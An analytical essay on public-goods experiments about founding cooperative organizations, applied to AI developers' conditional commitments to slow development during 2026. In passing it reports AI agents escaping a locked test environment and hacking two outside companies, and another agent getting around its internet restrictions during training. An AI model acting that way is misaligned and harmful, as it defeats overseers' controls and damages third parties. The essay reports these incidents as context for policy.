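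Each contributed point adds one point to the group's earnings, so efficiency is the average contribution divided by 20. Identical players with equal duties reached 91 percent efficiency with a vote, compared with 54 percent without one (p < 0.01). With unequal duties they reached only 57 percent, which was not reliably higher than without a vote (p = 0.75).

Unequal players reached 40 percent without a vote and about 70 percent with one, whichever division of duties they voted on. Equal duties produced more when the organization formed, but it formed less often under them, and the two effects cancelled out (p = 0.97). Unequal duties raised the average for players like Clara from 28.2 points to 33.6 and lowered it for players like Anna and Ben from 37.2 to 34.0.

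### What a refusal cost

Players gave up less by voting against the organization than it seems, because people still contributed something after a failed vote. The next table compares what each kind of player earned with the organization and after a failed vote. The earnings after a failed vote are calculated from the published averages.

| | Earns with the organization | Earned after a failed vote | Voted yes |
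|---|---|---|---|
| Identical players, equal duties | 40 | 26 | 95% |
| Identical players, unequal duties: gives 20 | 32 | 30 | 48% |
| Identical players, unequal duties: gives 8 | 44 | 29 | 68% |
| Unequal players, equal duties: Anna and Ben | 45 | 27 | 96% |
| Unequal players, equal duties: Clara | 30 | 26 | 60% |
| Unequal players, unequal duties: Anna and Ben | 36 | 27 | 90% |
| Unequal players, unequal duties: Clara | 36 | 25 | 94% |

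When Clara vetoed equal duties, she gave up about 4 points, or 10 cents, while Anna and Ben lost about 18 points each. An identical player who had to give 20 points while another gave 8 lost only about 2 points by refusing. Because the players who refused lost so little, an α of about 0.3 is enough to explain either refusal.

Some of the refusals may have been selfish. If identical players each give more than 12 points without an organization, they each earn more than 32, and a player with the full duty is better off refusing. The players who refused most often also had the least to gain, so the experiment can't fully separate a dislike of inequality from a small reward as reasons for refusing.

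In one case, selfishness doesn't explain the votes: an identical player who had to give only 8 points voted no 32 percent of the time, although he would have earned about 15 points more with the organization. The inequality-aversion formula doesn't explain this well either. Because β (how much a player minds being ahead) is below 1, the formula predicts that he will refuse only if he expects the group to give more than 12 points each without an organization. Perhaps he didn't take the vote seriously, because the other two players approved only about half the time and his own "no" often changed nothing.

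Kube and colleagues also asked subjects how they would split €10 and what offer they would reject, with no money at stake. Among players like Clara, those who rejected more offers also voted no slightly more often (correlation 0.11, p = 0.05). The p-value appears to treat their 320 votes as independent, but only 16 people cast them, so this is very weak evidence. Among the identical players who had to give 20 points, there was no significant correlation.

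The control groups provide better evidence that people care about final earnings. Without any rule, players like Clara gave 5.3 points on average and players like Anna and Ben gave 9.4, so the two types earned nearly the same, 26.8 and 28.7 points.

### Why more groups succeeded without outsiders

In the Bonn experiment, where nobody could stay out, the identical players with equal duties founded an organization 87 percent of the time. In IF65, the version of the 2009 game with nearly the same MPCR, groups founded a grand organization in only 41 percent of rounds, mostly because somebody had stayed out.

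Kube and colleagues attribute their higher founding rates to unanimity and describe the 2009 game as requiring less than unanimous support. That is a little misleading, because a single volunteer could stop the organization in both games. But in Bonn, a player who refused could not hope that the others would go ahead without him.

The Bonn rule alone doesn't guarantee a founding rate like 87 percent. In Hamburg, Gerber and colleagues tested a full participation requirement, which is in effect the same rule, and groups founded an organization only 57 percent of the time. The Hamburg groups had four players, and each gained 12 points from the organization instead of 20.

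Unequal players would probably find it harder to agree if they could stay out. Suppose Clara stays out and the other two give all their points. Anna and Ben then earn 30 each, more than the 20 they would earn if nobody contributed. Clara earns 40, more than the 36 she would get under the division designed to make membership fair to her. If Ben stays out instead, Clara would earn only 20 as a member, so she has no reason to go ahead with the organization. The player who gains least from the project can therefore most easily leave the contributing to the others.

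*Endogenous Institution Formation for Public Good Provision*, a theoretical article in the *Manchester School*, studies unequal players who can form an organization that binds only its members. In its first model, the organization forms only if each member values the project more than a threshold that depends on their share of the contributions. In the example, Clara and Anna would each contribute half the points if Ben stayed out, and Clara's return of 1/2 is just too low to make that worthwhile for her.

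### Dividing the gains instead

Reducing Clara's duty means the group earns 108 points instead of 120. Payments between members could avoid this loss. If all three gave 20 points, and Anna and Ben then paid Clara 5 points each, everyone would earn 40. Kube and colleagues suggest redistribution as a next step but did not test it. Members would also have to keep a second promise, to hand over points after the project has paid out.

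They also expected larger groups to have more trouble, especially if the benefits were unequal. The larger groups that Detemple and Kosfeld tested had identical players, so the results don't show whether unequal benefits make the trouble worse.

### Rules for sharing the burden

The Bonn groups voted on one fixed proposal, but real negotiators also argue about how much to do in total. In *The impact of burden sharing rules on the voluntary provision of public goods*, Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014) had each player propose a minimum total contribution for the group. The smallest proposal became binding, so any player could reduce the minimum to zero. A rule set by the experimenters then divided this minimum among the players, who could give more if they wished. Each group had two players with an MPCR of 0.7 and two with an MPCR of 0.3, and all started with 20 points.

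The binding total averaged 19 of 80 points under a rule that all four players owed the same amount, and 30 under a rule that set each player's amount to equalize earnings as far as possible.

| Average earnings, last five rounds | MPCR of 0.3 | MPCR of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| Equal contributions | 22.1 | 32.1 |
| Equal earnings | 28.5 | 31.3 |

The low-return players gained nothing from a rule of equal contributions, so they would have had no reason to vote for it if asked. The rule of equal earnings raised their earnings by about 6 points. Kesternich and colleagues conclude that it was the best rule for both types. That is slightly too strong, since the high-return players earned a little more under equal contributions, though the difference is not statistically significant.

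In another treatment, each type set a separate minimum for its own members, somewhat like small climate agreements among similar countries. Players earned an average of 26.8 points in the last five rounds, compared with 29.9 when one rule equalized everyone's earnings. High-return players contributed less when they could agree only with each other.

### Voting on the rule itself

The experimenters chose the rule in those groups, but in *Voting for Burden Sharing Rules in Public Goods Games* (Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm, 2017) the players chose it. Three players, each with an MPCR of 0.6, started with 20, 30 and 40 points. They had up to three rounds of voting to choose between equal contributions, equal earnings, and contributions in proportion to their starting points. If they failed to agree, they played the plain public goods game. Once they had a rule, the smallest proposal again set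 the total.

Of the 29 groups that needed a majority, 28 reached agreement (97 percent), but only 18 of the 31 that needed unanimity did (58 percent). Three players voting at random would reach a majority within three rounds 99 percent of the time and unanimity only 30 percent of the time. The majority groups therefore did no better than chance, while the unanimity groups did much better, even though they couldn't talk.

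The poorest players chose equal earnings in 71 percent of their votes and the richest in 20 percent. Half of the richest players' votes were for equal contributions. Under unanimity, the share of their votes for equal contributions fell from 61 percent in the first round to 24 percent in the third, and most of them moved to proportional contributions. They did not shift in this way under majority voting, where the other two players could outvote them. Of the 46 groups that agreed, 28 chose equal earnings, 13 proportional contributions and five equal contributions.

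The 14 groups that failed to agree earned 36.5 points per player on average, while groups that played the plain game from the start earned 44.0. Some of this gap may exist because less cooperative groups were more likely to fail to agree. All the groups that could vote, including those that failed to agree, averaged 46.6 points, but they did reliably better than the plain game only in the last five rounds.

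Some kinds of inequality may make cooperation easier. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which groups could prevent simulated dangerous climate change by contributing enough. Groups whose members stood to lose unequal amounts succeeded more often than groups of identical players. Unequal wealth made no significant difference, alone or combined with unequal losses. Perhaps players who stand to lose a lot have enough reason to contribute more than their share.

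## Why do people vote down an organization that would pay them?

The players in Bonn mostly refused organizations that would have left them earning less than somebody else. In the founding game, Clara may likewise refuse a three-member organization because Dan would earn more than she would. But she would also vote no if she wanted to pressure Dan into joining next time, if she thought the organization made sense only with everyone in it, or if she had misunderstood the payoffs. These explanations have different implications for large groups and for agreements that people can attempt only once.

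### Dislike of inequality

Kosfeld and colleagues favor inequality aversion as the explanation, partly because groups refused three-member organizations less often when the project paid more (63 percent of the time at an MPCR of 0.65, compared with 77 percent at 0.4). This is weak evidence, because refusing costs more when the project pays more, and people do most things, including making mistakes, less often when they cost more.

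The Frankfurt participants who voted against smaller organizations are better evidence, because they voted for the grand organization, which includes every player, 96 to 100 percent of the time. They evidently objected to the absence of some players.

The difficulty is how strong the dislike has to be. Suppose that eleven of the twelve players in a Frankfurt group volunteer and Dan stays out:

- The members contribute 110 points, and the project pays every player 0.2 × 110 = 22.
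- Clara pays the fee of 1 point and earns 21. Dan also keeps his 10 points and earns 32.
- Dan is 11 points ahead of her. The inequality formula divides this by her eleven fellow players, so his lead costs her α × 11/11, or simply α.
- If the vote fails and nobody contributes, she earns 10.

Clara therefore votes no only if 21 − α is less than 10, that is, if α is above 11. In practice, players in groups of twelve gave an average of 1.6 points after a failed vote and earned about 12.2, which lowers the threshold to 8.8. With seven volunteers out of eight, the same adjustment lowers it from 6.4 to 4.4.

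Few people seem to have an α that high. Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022) pooled 145 estimates of α and found a mean of 0.47, with a 95 percent probability that the true mean lies between 0.30 and 0.64. Most of these estimates are averages, so some individuals must be well above them. When Fehr and Schmidt proposed the model in 1999, they matched it to earlier bargaining experiments by assuming an α of 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent and 4 for 10 percent.

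The next table applies that distribution to the founding game with one player missing. It assumes that people vote independently and that nobody contributes after a failed vote.

| Volunteers | α needed to refuse | People with such an α | Predicted approval | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 (2009, MPCR 0.4) | 0.48 | 70% | 3% | 23% |
| 3 of 4 (2009, MPCR 0.65) | 2.66 | 10% | 73% | 37% |
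| 3 of 4 (Frankfurt) | 1.91 | 10% | 73% | 44% |
| 7 of 8 (Frankfurt) | 6.36 | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| 11 of 12 (Frankfurt) | 11 | 0% | 100% | 28% |

The prediction in the first row is sensitive to how people with an α of 0.5 vote, because they are barely above the threshold. If they voted yes, predicted approval would be 22 percent, almost exactly the actual rate. The model predicts the last two rows badly, even with the adjusted thresholds of 4.4 and 8.8.

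### The reply from Detemple and Kosfeld

Detemple and Kosfeld used the points that subjects actually gave to calculate how high a naysayer's α must be when exactly three quarters of the group volunteer. The threshold is 1.24 in groups of four, 1.94 in groups of eight and 1.70 in groups of twelve. They compare these thresholds with the α values that Blanco, Engelmann and Normann measured for 61 people in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2011). Of these people, 18 (30 percent) had an α of at least 1.25, while naysayers made up only about 15 to 20 percent of all the Frankfurt subjects. By this comparison, more than enough people dislike inequality strongly to account for the naysayers.

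The calibration explains votes against organizations that include three quarters of the group, but those are the easiest votes to explain. With only one player outside the organization, 30 percent of votes in groups of eight and 10 percent in groups of twelve were still against it, and the calibration doesn't explain these. Detemple and Kosfeld write that inequality aversion may not be a main reason for these votes, or that some people's aversion may be so strong that the higher threshold in larger groups makes no difference. The second possibility would require an α of about 9 or more in groups of twelve.

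The standard way of measuring α can't rule this out. Blanco and colleagues used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of £20 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Responders with an α of 5 or 11 would both turn down £9, because the proposer would keep £11, and both would accept £10. Since proposers could offer only whole pounds, the two responders would make the same choices throughout the game.

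Similar shares of naysayers and people with a high α are also weak evidence that they are the same people. Blanco and colleagues had each subject play four games and found that the inequality model predicted the overall results fairly well but often failed for individuals. Someone who rejected low offers in the ultimatum game didn't necessarily behave as the model predicts in the other games.

Perhaps the formula compares Clara with the wrong people. It averages over everyone, so a single free-rider counts for little in a large group. If she compares herself only with Dan, his full 11-point lead counts, and she refuses when α is above 0.64 in a group of four, 0.91 in a group of eight and 1 in a group of twelve. Many people have an α in that range. This version fits the larger groups much better, but it needs testing on new data because it is easy to fit a formula to known results.

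Clara may also care more about what Dan did than about what he earns. People often pay to punish someone who has treated them badly, which is called negative reciprocity. Fehr and Charness (2025) review evidence for reciprocity in *Social Preferences* and conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority. Detemple and Kosfeld argue that their inequality model covers this motive at least roughly, if members see staying out as deliberately unkind.

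But a "no" vote punishes the other volunteers too. In a group of twelve, Dan loses 22 points, while Clara and the ten other volunteers lose 11 each. In a group of four, only two other volunteers lose, and they lose 7 points each. The greater harm to other volunteers could be why the share of yes votes was highest in groups of twelve, if that difference isn't just chance.

### Refusing now to bring Dan in later

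Groups stayed together for 20 rounds in both Amsterdam and Frankfurt, so even a selfish volunteer could have a good reason to vote down an organization. In the 2009 game with an MPCR of 0.4, Clara loses 3.33 points by voting down a three-member organization. If Dan joins in the next round, she earns 8.17 points more that round than she would with three members. She more than recovers her losses if one refusal in three leads Dan to join and stay for two rounds.

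This motive explains why people refuse partial organizations and accept grand ones, even if they don't care about fairness. It also fits the 2009 groups in which the outsider came back after a refusal. But the incentive shrinks as the group grows, because a twelfth member adds much less to Clara's earnings than a fourth member does.

The table uses the Frankfurt payoffs for a group in which only Dan is missing. The cost of a "no" vote takes into account what players gave after failed votes. The last column assumes that players decide independently.

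| Group size | Clara loses by refusing | Clara gains per round if Dan joins | Outsiders who volunteered next round | Chance of a grand organization next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 6 | 45% | 17% |
| 8 | 7.0 | 3 | 28% | 11% |
| 12 | 8.8 | 2 | 28% | 7% |

At these rates, a refusal in a group of four breaks even if the resulting grand organization lasts about two rounds. The organization would have to last about 22 rounds in a group of eight and about 65 in a group of twelve, but the whole game lasted only 20. Strategic refusal can therefore explain many "no" votes in groups of four, but it was unprofitable in the larger groups. People may still have tried it, since they didn't know these rates in advance.

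Even the 45 percent may overstate how well refusals worked, because some outsiders would have joined anyway. Detemple and Kosfeld don't report the relevant comparison, which is how often outsiders volunteered in the next round after their group went ahead without them.

Votes in the last round would test whether people refuse in order to influence others, because no later rounds remain. Neither article reports those votes by number of volunteers, and neither experiment included a version that people played only once or with new partners each round.

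However, the published figures for the 2009 game with an MPCR of 0.65 show some refusals in the last round. In round 20, 32 of the 44 subjects volunteered, and their groups founded three grand organizations and three partial ones. The grand organizations had 12 members in total and the partial ones at most nine, so at least 11 volunteers were in the five groups that founded nothing. Each group had only four players, so at least two of those five groups had two or more volunteers. An organization of that size would have paid its members, yet somebody voted it down. Two groups is only a lower limit, and the figures don't show whether everyone in these groups had volunteered.

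The trend over the rounds is mixed. If refusals were mainly strategic, groups should have approved partial organizations more often as the end approached. They did with an MPCR of 0.65, but with an MPCR of 0.4 approval rose only from 13 percent in the first 15 rounds to 22 percent in the last five. In the Frankfurt groups of four, approval of three-member organizations fell slightly, from 48 percent in the first ten rounds to 41 percent in the last ten.

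### The whole group as an obvious target

People who can't talk to each other often coordinate on whatever option stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. "Everybody joins" stands out more than "three of us join and one doesn't" because nobody has to guess who stays out. The volunteers' guesses in 2009 fit this. From the first round on, they thought four volunteers more likely than any other number, though at an MPCR of 0.4 they at first gave four a 38 percent chance and three a 35 percent chance.

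A focal point explains why players aim for the grand organization, but it doesn't obviously explain why they refuse a smaller one once they know that Dan has stayed out. Kosfeld and colleagues accept that the beliefs are consistent with a focal point, but argue that the frequent refusals show that other forces, such as equality and fairness, also matter.

That answer is good but incomplete, because the vote is also a coordination problem. If Clara expects Anna or Ben to refuse, her own vote changes nothing, and she may as well refuse too. An expectation that people will reject any organization that doesn't include everyone could therefore sustain itself, even among people who would gladly accept three members. In the Frankfurt groups of eight with seven volunteers, 70 percent of the votes were in favor. If votes were independent, the other six volunteers would all vote yes only 12 percent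 of the time, so a volunteer's own "no" would usually not change the outcome.

People who voted no expected few volunteers. This counts against the explanation, since people holding out for full participation should have expected more volunteers than others did. The Bonn experiment also counts against it, because every organization there covered the whole group, and groups still rejected those that left some members earning less than others.

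### Confusion and slow learning

The founding game is complicated, and Kosfeld and colleagues think groups in their 2009 experiment learned it more slowly when the MPCR was lower. Groups with an MPCR of 0.4 took many rounds to learn to approve even the grand organization. At 0.65, approval was already 88 percent in the first ten rounds and rose to 93 percent in the last ten.

If confusion also caused the refusals of partial organizations, practice should have reduced them. The Frankfurt data are a good test of this because other mistakes did disappear with practice. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

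| Organizations approved in Frankfurt | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4, one or two volunteers | 16 of 51 | 1 of 46 |
| Groups of 4, three volunteers | 19 of 40 | 13 of 32 |
| Groups of 8, six or seven volunteers | 4 of 46 | 6 of 49 |
| Groups of 8, all volunteers | 11 of 15 | 19 of 20 |
| Groups of 12, nine to eleven volunteers | 3 of 33 | 9 of 61 |

Groups of four almost entirely stopped founding one- and two-member organizations, which paid less than players typically earned without an organization. Groups of eight learned to approve the grand organization. But groups of all three sizes kept rejecting most almost-grand organizations, and about a fifth of the people who voted on them in the last ten rounds still rejected every one. These voters did about as well on the control questions as other subjects.

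Confusion does seem to explain some of the refusals in groups of four. These groups voted down 39 of 99 grand organizations, including 22 of 59 in the last ten rounds, although no free-rider was involved. Even a volunteer who refused and then gave nothing would have earned only about 17 points, compared with 23 in the organization. If votes were independent, about 12 percent of the votes on grand organizations in groups of four were against, compared with 24 percent when one player was missing. So perhaps half of the "no" votes on three-member organizations had nothing to do with the outsider. In groups of eight, the same calculation gives 2 percent against the grand organization and 30 percent when one player was missing, so the outsider clearly explains most of the "no" votes there.

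### An experiment that could decide

Of the four motives, a persistent dislike of paying for free-riders best explains the "no" votes, especially in the larger groups. It is much less clear whether these voters dislike Dan's earnings or his decision. Strategic refusal probably added some "no" votes in groups of four, and confusion probably added some in the early rounds.

An easy first step would be to count the last-round votes. The replication data of Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) and the Frankfurt data are both public. If round 20 in Frankfurt was like the rest of the last ten rounds, about 14 groups had an almost-grand set of volunteers, which would give around a hundred individual votes. That is enough to notice if refusals had nearly vanished, but too few to detect a modest drop.

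A better test would change one feature of the game at a time. In one version, players would meet new partners every round, so a refusal couldn't influence anyone they would meet again. In a second, a lottery would choose the outsider, who could neither join nor be blamed for staying out. In a third, a computer would take the outsider's place, and nobody would receive its earnings. The table shows how a volunteer with each motive should vote on an organization of the other three players.

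| Motive | New partners | Lottery | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes earning less than Dan | No | No | Yes |
| Wants to punish Dan for staying out | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wants to pressure Dan into joining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sees full membership as the only target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misunderstands the payoffs | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

Punishment and the focal point produce the same votes here, so the experiment would also have to ask players how they expect the other volunteers to vote. The focal point alone can't explain a no vote from someone who expects everyone else to vote yes.

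The experimenter could ask every player how he would vote for each possible number of volunteers, and then use the votes for the number who actually volunteer. Every player would vote on a three-member organization, even if his group never had exactly three volunteers. If 24 percent refuse in the ordinary game, an experiment would need about 160 people in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 12 percent. The Frankfurt experiment had only 56 people in its groups of four.

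### What the Kyoto remarks show

Kosfeld and colleagues suggest that fairness also affected how other countries reacted when the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, but neither of their two examples is clearly about fairness. Robert Hill, the Australian minister, only doubted that the protocol would work without the United States. If too few countries remained to make their effort worthwhile, even selfish members would have refused to go ahead.

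The Dutch council's advice is equally ambiguous about motive. A country may relax its commitments because it resents a free-rider, because it expects little benefit, or because it wants to spend less on cutting emissions anyway. Hill's remark may have been an excuse too, since Australia did not ratify the protocol until 2007. At best, these remarks are evidence that governments care who else joins.

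Studies of shared forests and pastures give the fairness explanation better support. Kosfeld and colleagues quote Margaret McKean, who writes that the co-owners of a commons don't need equal shares but must regard the division as fair. She says that a subgroup that feels cheated stops investing in the commons and may vandalize it. This reaction is stronger than a "no" vote, and the co-owners have much more to lose than the participants in an experiment.

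## Do AI developers and states make restraint conditional on others joining?

Governments' remarks about the Kyoto Protocol left it unclear why they hesitated. Several AI developers were more explicit during 2026, stating what they would do alone and what they would do only if others did too. The table lists the main arrangements up to December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who it binds | To what | Condition about others |
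|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy (February) | Anthropic | Delaying very capable models until they are safe enough | It has a significant lead, or all close competitors are careful |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | Nobody | – | Asks for an international effort |
| Training pauses (August and September) | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Stopping some training | None |
| Embedded evaluators (September) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Letting outside evaluators in | None |
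| US–China dialogue (September) | Neither side to any limit | Talks and an incident channel | Both take part |
| White House accord (September) | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls and outside audits | None that a signatory could enforce |
| Delay and waiting period (November) | Anthropic | Starting its next model later and using new models more slowly | None |

### Anthropic's written conditions

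Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the most detailed conditions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause development that did not depend on what other developers did.

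Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 24 February. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It writes that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

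An appendix lists what Anthropic still promises about "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
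- **Everyone else is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with even one careless competitor. This is a large gap, because close races are common. Anthropic does list protections it plans to keep or build whatever others do, such as its safeguards against helping people make biological weapons.

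Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is similar to holding out for the grand organization, since one careless competitor cancels it. But a player can safely commit first under a rule that requires everyone to join, whereas Anthropic's promise takes effect only once its competitors are already careful. If every developer made the same promise, they might all be careful, or they might all wait for somebody else to start. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the condition is met, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

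The older promise was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who takes significant responsibility for it, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

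### Pauses that waited for nobody

Within months, both leading developers held back some of their training without asking others to do the same. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

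In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

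OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the condition concerned its own safety and not its rivals' behavior. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, described the pause as a real competitive disadvantage, which the company accepted without knowing what its rivals would do.

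These pauses are evidence against the simple view that nobody holds back until everybody does. They are much weaker evidence that developers would found a partial club, because a company that stops training on its own is like a player who contributes without an organization. Subjects in the 2009 experiment also contributed without one.

The companies also had their own reasons to stop. A developer whose agents have just attacked other companies may face lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, and it needs time to find out what went wrong. Stopping therefore partly benefited the company itself, so it's hard to tell how much it gave up for others.

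### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists. A day later, thezvi counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

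*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in case a slowdown ever became necessary. The letter commits nobody to slowing down, so signing it required little sacrifice. But the signatories asked for government support for an international effort when they could have asked their own employers to make promises to each other.

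*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that, three weeks later, the companies still had no formal agreement to slow down. It mentions two plans that could have a similar effect. The White House intended to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test models across the industry.

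### One step alone, two steps together

In September, Anthropic's chief executive divided restraint into what his company would do alone and what it would not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

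1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone and called on governments to require it of others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
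3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The step Anthropic took alone requires it to give up some secrecy and convenience, but not much speed. Limits on speed, which could make a company fall behind its competitors, depend on other companies and governments joining. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. His offer is conditional, but he did not say how many companies would be enough.

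The evaluators are also useful for later steps, because a company has little reason to make a promise if it can't see whether its rivals are keeping theirs. In the founding game, the computer contributed the members' points, so nobody had to check whether members had contributed.

Altman agreed within days that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he also accepted that focusing more on safety would involve trade-offs. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Neither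 reply endorsed the whole plan.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was more doubtful. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is an argument for voluntary contributions and against an organization that enforces them, but a company that hoped to benefit from a club without joining it could say the same.

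One company's example was therefore enough to bring in its main rival, at least for a step that required little sacrifice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says that once a few had done so, those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. If he is right, careful behavior gives a company an advantage that its rivals don't automatically share, which makes going first less of a sacrifice. Amodei is an interested party, and the mechanism he describes probably works better for practices that appeal to recruits than for delays that would cost rivals revenue.

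Anthropic has since begun to work with embedded evaluators, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Unlike members of the organizations in the laboratory experiments, these companies decide for themselves how much of a promise to keep.

### What governments have agreed to

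President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *‘Robust Internal Control’: Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

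Six companies, including Meta, joined the accord at once, so it looks like the closest thing yet to a restraint club. But its main duties concern how companies supervise themselves, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Nobody can enforce it, so a signatory that sees others falling short can do less itself.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei applauded the American steps, which he described as a hotline and encouragement of further cooperation. Such an arrangement doesn't require either country to give anything up, so it doesn't show whether either would accept a limit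 if the other did.

The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. The newspaper had some reason to see the club as directed against outsiders, because Amodei had paired the slowdown with restrictions on chip exports to China. In the founding game, by contrast, an organization can only help those who stay out.

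### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety by law

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

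Amodei proposed a similar waiting period of 60 to 90 days for US law, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported. This is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted on its own. The comparison is rough, because the 14 days are an experiment and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) notes that the period could grow. Still, it suggests that Anthropic will hold back a little by itself and considerably more if its American rivals have to do the same.

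How much a delay hurts a company depends on which rivals stay outside the agreement. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is nearly half of that lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind, so six weeks is only about a fifth of the American lead over them. A company that delays by a few weeks therefore risks more from its American rivals than from Chinese ones.

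OpenAI also argued on 30 November for shared safety standards, so that cautious companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI published its own figures first, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, and that Altman hoped developers could agree on common limits.

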